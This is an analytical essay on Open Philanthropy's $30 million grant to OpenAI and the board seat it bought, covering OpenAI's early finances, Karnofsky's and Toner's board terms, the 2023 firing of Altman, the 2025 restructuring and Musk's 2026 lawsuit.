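Hoffman found the purchase hard to reconcile with Open Philanthropy's other habits. It usually avoided becoming a grantee's dominant funder, partly because it feared giving bad guidance that nobody could resist. He asked why, if Karnofsky's judgement was good enough to steer OpenAI, Open Philanthropy didn't seek similar influence over other organizations. He also asked why, if other people knew more about AI safety, it didn't buy the seat for Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Karnofsky took the arguments about AI risk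 seriously, but so, to some extent, did the people he was supposed to influence. Musk had praised Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and given $10 million for safety research. Altman had written two blog posts on the dangers and asked a former head of MIRI for comments before publishing.

Hoffman would have preferred Karnofsky to ask Good Ventures for money to start a safety research organisation, where he would have full control and responsibility.

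Hoffman also worried about Karnofsky's family tie to Dario Amodei, though it wasn't his central objection. People with shared values often become close, and he wouldn't have minded the tie if the grant had been obviously good. It worried him because the grant lacked a clear and specific case.

Hoffman's verdict was milder than the titles of his posts suggest. He agreed with Open Philanthropy that builders of very powerful AI should cooperate in a closed effort instead of publishing everything. He saw "good narrow reasons" to expect the grant to improve matters at OpenAI, but he expected only "a small and ill-defined improvement", which would take up a lot of attention and might make OpenAI look more legitimate than it deserved. He wasn't sure that Open Philanthropy was wrong to make the grant.

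This concession depends on the money not mattering. Hoffman wrote that if the billion-dollar commitment was real, the grant clearly wasn't meant to increase OpenAI's funds.

### What OpenAI actually had

OpenAI's nonprofit never raised the $1 billion it had announced. OpenAI later said that Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, and that Musk urged them to announce $1 billion because a smaller figure would sound "hopeless". The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. According to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*, Musk gave about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017.

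The tax filings at ProPublica give the amounts by year. The last column assumes that Open Philanthropy paid $10 million in each calendar year of the grant.

| Year | Donations received | Spending | Net assets at year end | $10 million as a share of donations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8m | $11.2m | $2.6m | (before the grant) |
| 2017 | $33.2m | $28.7m | $7.1m | 30% |
| 2018 | $49.9m | $51.5m | $2.2m | 20% |
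| 2019 | $33.6m | $3.3m | $30.8m | 30% |

(Spending collapses in 2019 because OpenAI had set up its for-profit company by then, so that year's figure doesn't measure the size of the laboratory.)

Donations over the four years come to $130.5 million, so the grant was about 23 percent of what the nonprofit raised, not 3 percent. It would have paid for nearly thirteen months of OpenAI's spending at the 2017 rate, or seven months at the 2018 rate. In the LessWrong comments, a reader who rightly distrusted the pledge had used an estimate of $9 million a year, at which the grant would have lasted more than three years, but OpenAI was growing much faster than that estimate assumed.

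OpenAI also had almost no financial cushion. Without one $10 million grant payment, and with nothing else changed, it would have ended 2017 with net assets of about minus $3 million. Without two payments, it would have ended 2018 at about minus $18 million. In practice, it would have had to cut its spending or find money elsewhere.

So Kelsey was right about the pledge. Of Hoffman's two possibilities, the grant mostly fits the one in which the money mattered, which is the worse one for anyone who accepts his view of OpenAI. The figures also undermine Open Philanthropy's belief that OpenAI had plenty of other funding, which was why it was comfortable with its share of the budget.

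### Would someone else have paid?

OpenAI's finances got worse shortly after the grant. Musk, its biggest backer in 2017 according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, stopped his quarterly donations that year. Altman testified that OpenAI was running "on a shoestring" with very little cash left, according to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*.

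Other donors did step in. According to OpenAI, quoted in TipRanks' *OpenAI issues blog post on OpenAI's relations with Elon Musk*, Reid Hoffman (co-founder of LinkedIn, no relation to the critic) covered salaries and operations when Musk withheld funding during talks about a for-profit. In 2018 Gabe Newell, who runs the game company Valve, gave just over $20 million. PC Gamer's *Gabe Newell was an enthusiastic supporter of OpenAI in 2018* reports that this was the second-largest contribution in a court document listing donors other than Musk. Someone might likewise have filled the gap if Open Philanthropy had not made its grant.

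But OpenAI was already asking everyone it could. The Verge reported that OpenAI wanted $100 million in 2018 and raised slightly less than $50 million. If another $30 million had been easy to find, OpenAI would presumably have found it that year. Probably only part of the grant replaced money that other people would have given.

In the later forum discussion, the commenter close to the funder considered what would have happened without the grant, after rereading messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky. The commenter saw essentially no chance that OpenAI would never have started up, and it had already been running for more than a year by the time of the grant. The commenter thought that without the $30 million, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have brought forward both its next fundraising round, which came in 2019, and the creation of the for-profit,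 or that the original donors might have given more. The commenter doubted that the grant had sped OpenAI up at all and hoped that it had slowed OpenAI down.

Another participant replied that critics were imagining a world in which OpenAI still existed but had less money or had to accept worse terms from investors, and perhaps moved more slowly as a result.

A third objection was that research depends partly on luck. In 2017 nobody at OpenAI could know which experiments would work. After an expensive failure, a laboratory that is nearly broke may have to abandon an approach that it could have adjusted and tried again with more money. OpenAI needed an impressive result to attract the $1 billion that Microsoft later invested, and more money allowed it more attempts to get one.

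The participant who made this objection compared the research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of producing a winning ball, meaning a really impressive model. The chance of at least one win in *n* draws is 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

| Money without the grant | Chance of a win | Chance with $30 million more |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 63.4% | 72.9% |
| $1 billion | 99.996% | 99.997% |

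If OpenAI had actually had its $1 billion, the grant would have changed almost nothing. But it raised $130.5 million with the grant, or about $100 million without it, so the first row is close to its real position. In that row, the grant adds nearly ten percentage points.

In this model, the grant can add at most about ten points. The participant made up the 1 percent for illustration ("or whatever"), and it is close to the value at which an extra $30 million helps most. If each draw has a 0.1 percent chance of winning, the grant only raises OpenAI's overall chance of winning from about 10 to 12 percent. If each draw has a 10 percent chance, OpenAI is almost certain to win anyway. The model also assumes that nobody learns anything from a failed draw and that no one else puts in money.

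The commenter close to the funder disputed that last assumption. When its cash ran out, OpenAI would have needed only a result good enough to raise the missing $30 million, at whatever valuation investors would accept, not a result worth $1 billion. The commenter had sat on the board of Vicarious, which did only research for most of its life, and had watched it raise several rounds of funding on an exciting story and some modest milestones. This is a strong reply, and OpenAI had a better story than most. The commenter also suggested that OpenAI could have called on the original $1 billion in pledges, but that looks much weaker now that we know how little of it the donors paid.

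OpenAI was heading toward a for-profit structure with or without the grant. OpenAI says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing power. In July of that year, Sutskever told Musk that AGI could probably be built with less than $10 billion of hardware; $10 billion was more than 300 times the grant. By late 2017, the founders were negotiating with Musk over who would control a for-profit. Open Philanthropy's money may have delayed the search for investors by some months, but a charitable grant of that size could not have made the search unnecessary.

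## What the board seat achieved

Open Philanthropy's case for the grant depended on Karnofsky having real influence at OpenAI, and the more the money helped OpenAI, the more his influence had to achieve to justify the grant. The seat did matter in November 2023, when Helen Toner, who had taken over from Karnofsky, cast one of the four votes that fired Sam Altman as chief executive. Altman returned within five days, and Toner left the board.

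### Karnofsky's term

OpenAI made two large decisions about its governance while Karnofsky was a director. In 2018 it published a Charter and promised in it to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help that project instead. In March 2019, according to a timeline that OpenAI published during its dispute with Musk, it announced a "capped-profit" company within the nonprofit. The company could take investors' money but limited their returns.

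Both decisions fell under safety and governance, which Karnofsky oversaw as a director. The Charter's promise even addresses the race that worried Hoffman, if OpenAI keeps it. But there seems to be no public record of what Karnofsky did about either decision, so he may deserve a lot of the credit or blame, or hardly any.

Creating the new company made the board seat more powerful on paper. According to Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board*, the nonprofit kept full control, and OpenAI told investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft invested $1 billion on those terms. But OpenAI was hiring more people and training bigger models, so it would soon need more money, and Microsoft gained leverage that didn't depend on any vote.

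The only first-hand account of Karnofsky's term comes from the forum commenter close to the funder, who wrote that Karnofsky was "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to spend time on them. The commenter fairly added that it's hard to prove what difference any one director makes, but the account describes Karnofsky's efforts without identifying any results.

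Another participant remembered Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, mentioning that the seat had led to positive changes. Cotra apparently didn't think the grant was a bad decision in retrospect, but couldn't name the changes because of a non-disclosure agreement. This account is second-hand and from memory. Hoffman dismissed the idea of a secret project because anyone can claim to have one, and the same objection applies equally to secret benefits. But if the benefits were real and the agreement strict, outsiders would still hear only that unnamed positive changes had occurred.

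Karnofsky's answer to a question in 2022, after he had left the board, is slight evidence of how much he learned. Someone asked him about OpenAI's use of non-disparagement agreements, which stop former staff from criticising a company. He said he didn't know whether OpenAI used them and hadn't signed one himself. A critic later complained that he could have asked his contacts there, and could have made himself the person worried employees went to with such problems.

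The reviews Open Philanthropy had planned were an obvious place to explain what the board seat achieved, but it doesn't appear to have published any. Someone who searched its website and the Effective Altruism Forum found none, and a 2024 copy of its grant page still contains only the plan. Its database also listed no further grants to OpenAI. The searcher inferred that OpenAI had failed the test of being "a significant positive force". That may be right, but someone replied that OpenAI could raise money from investors after 2019, so another charitable grant would have been poor value even if Open Philanthropy was very pleased with the first.

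### Was Toner a successor?

Karnofsky resigned in 2021 to avoid a conflict of interest. His wife, Daniela Amodei, had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, so he was helping to oversee a competitor of her company. Open Philanthropy had disclosed the couple's engagement in 2017, when readers might reasonably have worried that it would make Karnofsky too friendly to OpenAI. Instead, the relationship led him to leave the board. Nobody could have been expected to foresee Anthropic, but his departure shows how fragile a partnership is when it depends on one person.

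According to the Wikipedia article *Helen Toner*, Karnofsky invited Toner to replace him in late 2021. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and was by then at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank that Open Philanthropy had set up with a $55 million grant. So Karnofsky chose a successor he knew and trusted.

Toner was not Open Philanthropy's representative, though. The published terms of the grant put Karnofsky on the board but included no right to name a successor, and the three years of payments were over. In *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Karnofsky later described the arrangement to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as a seat "for a few years". The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury in Musk's lawsuit that directors of a nonprofit owe their loyalty to its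 mission. Open Philanthropy could not legally have told Toner how to vote.

Another director, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, had joined in November 2018, during Karnofsky's term. McCauley was also on the board of Effective Ventures, an effective altruist charity to which Open Philanthropy gave more than $11 million in 2022. No evidence connects the OpenAI grant to McCauley's appointment, but its critics and admirers often count both seats together.

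### What the directors could find out

Directors can't object to decisions they haven't heard about, and Toner and McCauley both described a board that often heard late, in depositions that Musk's lawyers played at the 2026 trial. Toner said the directors learned of ChatGPT when the public did, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication before the release, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reported.

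OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review risky models before release. Toner saw its procedures become "less slapdash" over time, according to Local News Matters (2026), but also learned that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without the safety board's approval. In November 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a review, and Altman told the directors that it didn't need one.

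McCauley joined the board believing that OpenAI's structure would resist pressure from investors. But the structure worked only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed, and McCauley came to have "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

None of these witnesses is neutral. Toner and McCauley had lost a fight with Altman, Musk's side called them, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, publicly rejected Toner and McCauley's account. Still, three directors agree that the board was badly informed, which is what one would expect of part-time directors at such a fast-growing company. Open Philanthropy had planned for Karnofsky to visit about once a week.

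### The five days

By late 2023, departures had reduced the board to six people: Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora. After senior executives complained about Altman, the last four voted to remove him and told him in a video call on 17 November.

Firing Altman required four of the board's six votes, so the board could not have done it without Toner. The same is true of the other three who voted to fire him, but the seat Karnofsky had passed on to her was still enough to decide who ran the most prominent AI company in the world, which is far more power than anyone had reason to expect from a $30 million grant.

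After the board fired Altman on Friday, more than 500 of about 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the board resigned, and Microsoft offered to hire anyone who came. McCauley testified that she heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees about "an evil coup". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had criticised Altman's management but wanted him to stay, and thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". By Monday Sutskever had signed the letter and was apologising on X. Altman returned on Tuesday, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

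The directors could fire a chief executive but could not make the staff work for a new one. Microsoft had the money and computers to hire the whole staff, so their threat to leave was credible. If the directors had held out, they might have kept control of a nonprofit with very few researchers. Understanding AI pointed out during the crisis that this outcome would do little to slow dangerous AI and might shift power to companies that cared less about safety.

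The board also gave the staff little reason to take its side. It never explained the firing in detail at the time, and Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the firing was about trust and not AI safety, according to Fortune (2023). The two are hard to separate, because a board can't oversee safety if it doesn't believe the information it gets. But the directors used their greatest power in a dispute about candour and lost, which is discouraging for anyone who had hoped that the seat would one day stop a dangerous project.

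Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the replacement directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience". OpenAI disbanded two of its safety teams in 2024, and Campbell left.

### The 2025 restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

Until October 2025, a nonprofit wholly controlled OpenAI, at least legally. That month, OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit kept a 26 percent stake, then worth about $130 billion. According to Mentat's *A $130B nonprofit that gave away $7.5M*, the nonprofit made $7.5 million in grants the year before the conversion but has since pledged $1 billion for 2026.

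*Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, an analysis from the University of Western Australia, concludes that the Foundation controls the corporation in form, but that OpenAI is in practice "a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder". Several safeguards for the nonprofit remain, but they have significant gaps. The events of November 2023 had already shown that formal control means little when the staff and the main investor disagree with the board, so the restructuring mostly brought OpenAI's legal structure closer to how it already worked in practice.

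Musk's lawsuit could have reversed this. According to Fortune (2026), one question was whether Altman and Brockman broke a charitable trust by ending the nonprofit board's sole control of the business. Ruwitch (2026) reported that Musk wanted the court to remove both men, dismantle the for-profit and return up to $150 billion to the nonprofit. Schizer, whom Musk's lawyers had hired, testified that the nonprofit had given up a lot of value in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion, and again in 2025, without properly checking what it got in return. OpenAI's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion, and asked what part of its mission it couldn't afford. Schizer answered that it could have had more money. They were arguing about money, but Open Philanthropy had mainly wanted a say in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance.

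On 18 May 2026 the jury decided after two hours that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The court therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that Musk said he would appeal. The verdict left the 2025 structure in place, and OpenAI continued preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $1 trillion.

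### What Karnofsky thinks of it

Before the crisis, Karnofsky defended the grant when Patel asked about it. He agreed that faster AI progress is bad, all else equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some good precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He also wanted people to judge the grant separately from OpenAI, because much of its purpose was to take part in decisions at "a crucial early time". His overall verdict is garbled in the transcript, where he says he doesn't look back on the grant as "one of the better grants we've made, not one of the worse ...". Given everything else he said, he probably meant that it was one of the better ones.

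Karnofsky was working at Anthropic when he gave the July 2025 interview in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. His wife is Anthropic's president, and the interviewer estimated the family's stake at tens of millions of dollars, conceivably hundreds of millions. Karnofsky called concern about this "totally legitimate" and said people shouldn't trust him in general. When the interviewer asked whether the pressure on unusual company structures, including OpenAI's, had disillusioned him, he said he was "less positive" than before. Around 2020 he had been "kind of desperate" for something solid to do about AI, and governance appealed to him because it seemed hard to undo. He now put more weight on the risk that such structures go wrong in unexpected ways and cause a backlash. He still didn't think they were useless, and he described Anthropic's version,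 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as an experiment.

This view is more cautious than the one he gave Patel, but he wasn't asked about the grant, so it isn't a retraction. His career advice in the same interview seems more relevant. He thought eight or nine out of ten talented people who care about safety should join the most responsible company they can find, and only one or two should go where safety has less support. He said the people who had tried the second approach tended to have "walked away disappointed". He was talking about employees, but Open Philanthropy had taken something like the second approach with its board seat.

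### Was it a bad bet or a bad ending?

Other people's opinions changed quickly with events. In mid-2023 one commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum called the grant quite likely the best that Open Philanthropy had ever made. The commenter argued that making the AI race 0.001 percent faster and OpenAI 5 percent more focused on alignment would be an amazingly good trade, but admitted that the real speed-up was probably much larger. The other person in the exchange thought that a speed-up of even 0.1 percent might outweigh the benefit, but wasn't confident.

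The same commenter thought the money mattered much less than the people. Effective altruists who went to work at OpenAI might have brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years, though the commenter still guessed that their presence was good overall. The grant was not responsible for most of them. Nobody knows the true share, but if the grant's endorsement effect accounted for a tenth, to pick a figure for illustration, the grant would have brought powerful AI forward by between two and a half weeks and three and a half months through recruitment alone. Hoffman had worried about this effect.

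Someone else in that discussion thought the grant had already proved worthwhile, because OpenAI had just promised 20 percent of its computing power to alignment. The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by 2023, to be used over four years. Someone pointed out in reply that the computing power used in training was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate it grows 311-fold in four years, so a fifth of the 2023 amount would be about 0.06 percent of the 2027 amount. The team meant to use the promised computing power was one of the two that OpenAI disbanded in 2024. There is also no evidence that Toner or Karnofsky brought about the promise.

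In 2024 Stephen Fowler, a LessWrong user, started a much angrier argument. Fowler wrote that companies rarely turn down huge profits and power, so it was predictable that OpenAI would put capabilities ahead of safety, and that everyone involved in recommending the grant should stay away from decisions about AI safety in future. When pressed, Fowler gave more specific complaints:

- The seat had achieved little, since the board couldn't make Altman's removal stick.
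- The grant let OpenAI pass itself off as safer than it was, and encouraged people to work there.
- It may have brought dangerous AI closer.
- The same money could have funded an organisation the size of MIRI for about a decade, or saved about 1,300 children.

One respondent objected that Fowler had to show the grant was obviously bad in 2017, not just that it had turned out badly. The respondent argued that prediction markets had given Altman a real chance of staying out after the firing, and that if he had, hardly anyone who favoured the firing would call the seat ineffective. Fowler was slightly persuaded but thought Open Philanthropy had known far more about OpenAI than the bettors did. Another respondent thought the whole effort was probably harmful in hindsight but had been a great bet at the time. A third warned that if funders lose their jobs over visible failures, they will make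 safe grants, because nobody punishes them for passing up good risks.

Another respondent thought $30 million still didn't look like a terrible price for a board seat at what became the leading AI company, with a structure that might have let a nonprofit control it. In the respondent's view, losing the seat "killed all value of this deal." About half the board cared especially about AI safety at the start of 2023, and none of its members did a year later, yet the respondent saw little sign that anyone had fought to keep those places.

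This is partly right. Better preparation, an explanation that the staff could accept, or more directors in reserve might have changed the result. But Toner filled the seat after Karnofsky resigned, and she lost it by voting against the chief executive. If its holder can keep the seat only by never opposing the chief executive in an important vote, it is worth much less than the respondent's price suggests, even if it still lets someone ask awkward questions.

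If Altman offered the seat as freely as the commenter close to the funder remembered, the board had authority over him partly because he chose to grant it, and in 2023 he had enough support from staff and Microsoft to take it back.

Fowler's post makes several of Hoffman's points, about credibility, recruitment and speed, without citing him, though someone in the discussion linked to a different Hoffman post, about blame. The LessWrong threads of 2020 and 2021 do cite his OpenAI post. Hoffman doesn't seem to have published a later verdict on the grant. One of Fowler's respondents suggested that the best evidence of a predictable failure would be people who had predicted it at the time, and that without such people it wasn't clear who should have been making the decisions instead. Hoffman had at least predicted that the seat would bring only a small improvement, though he expected it to be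 a distraction and didn't predict the board's failed attempt to fire Sam Altman.
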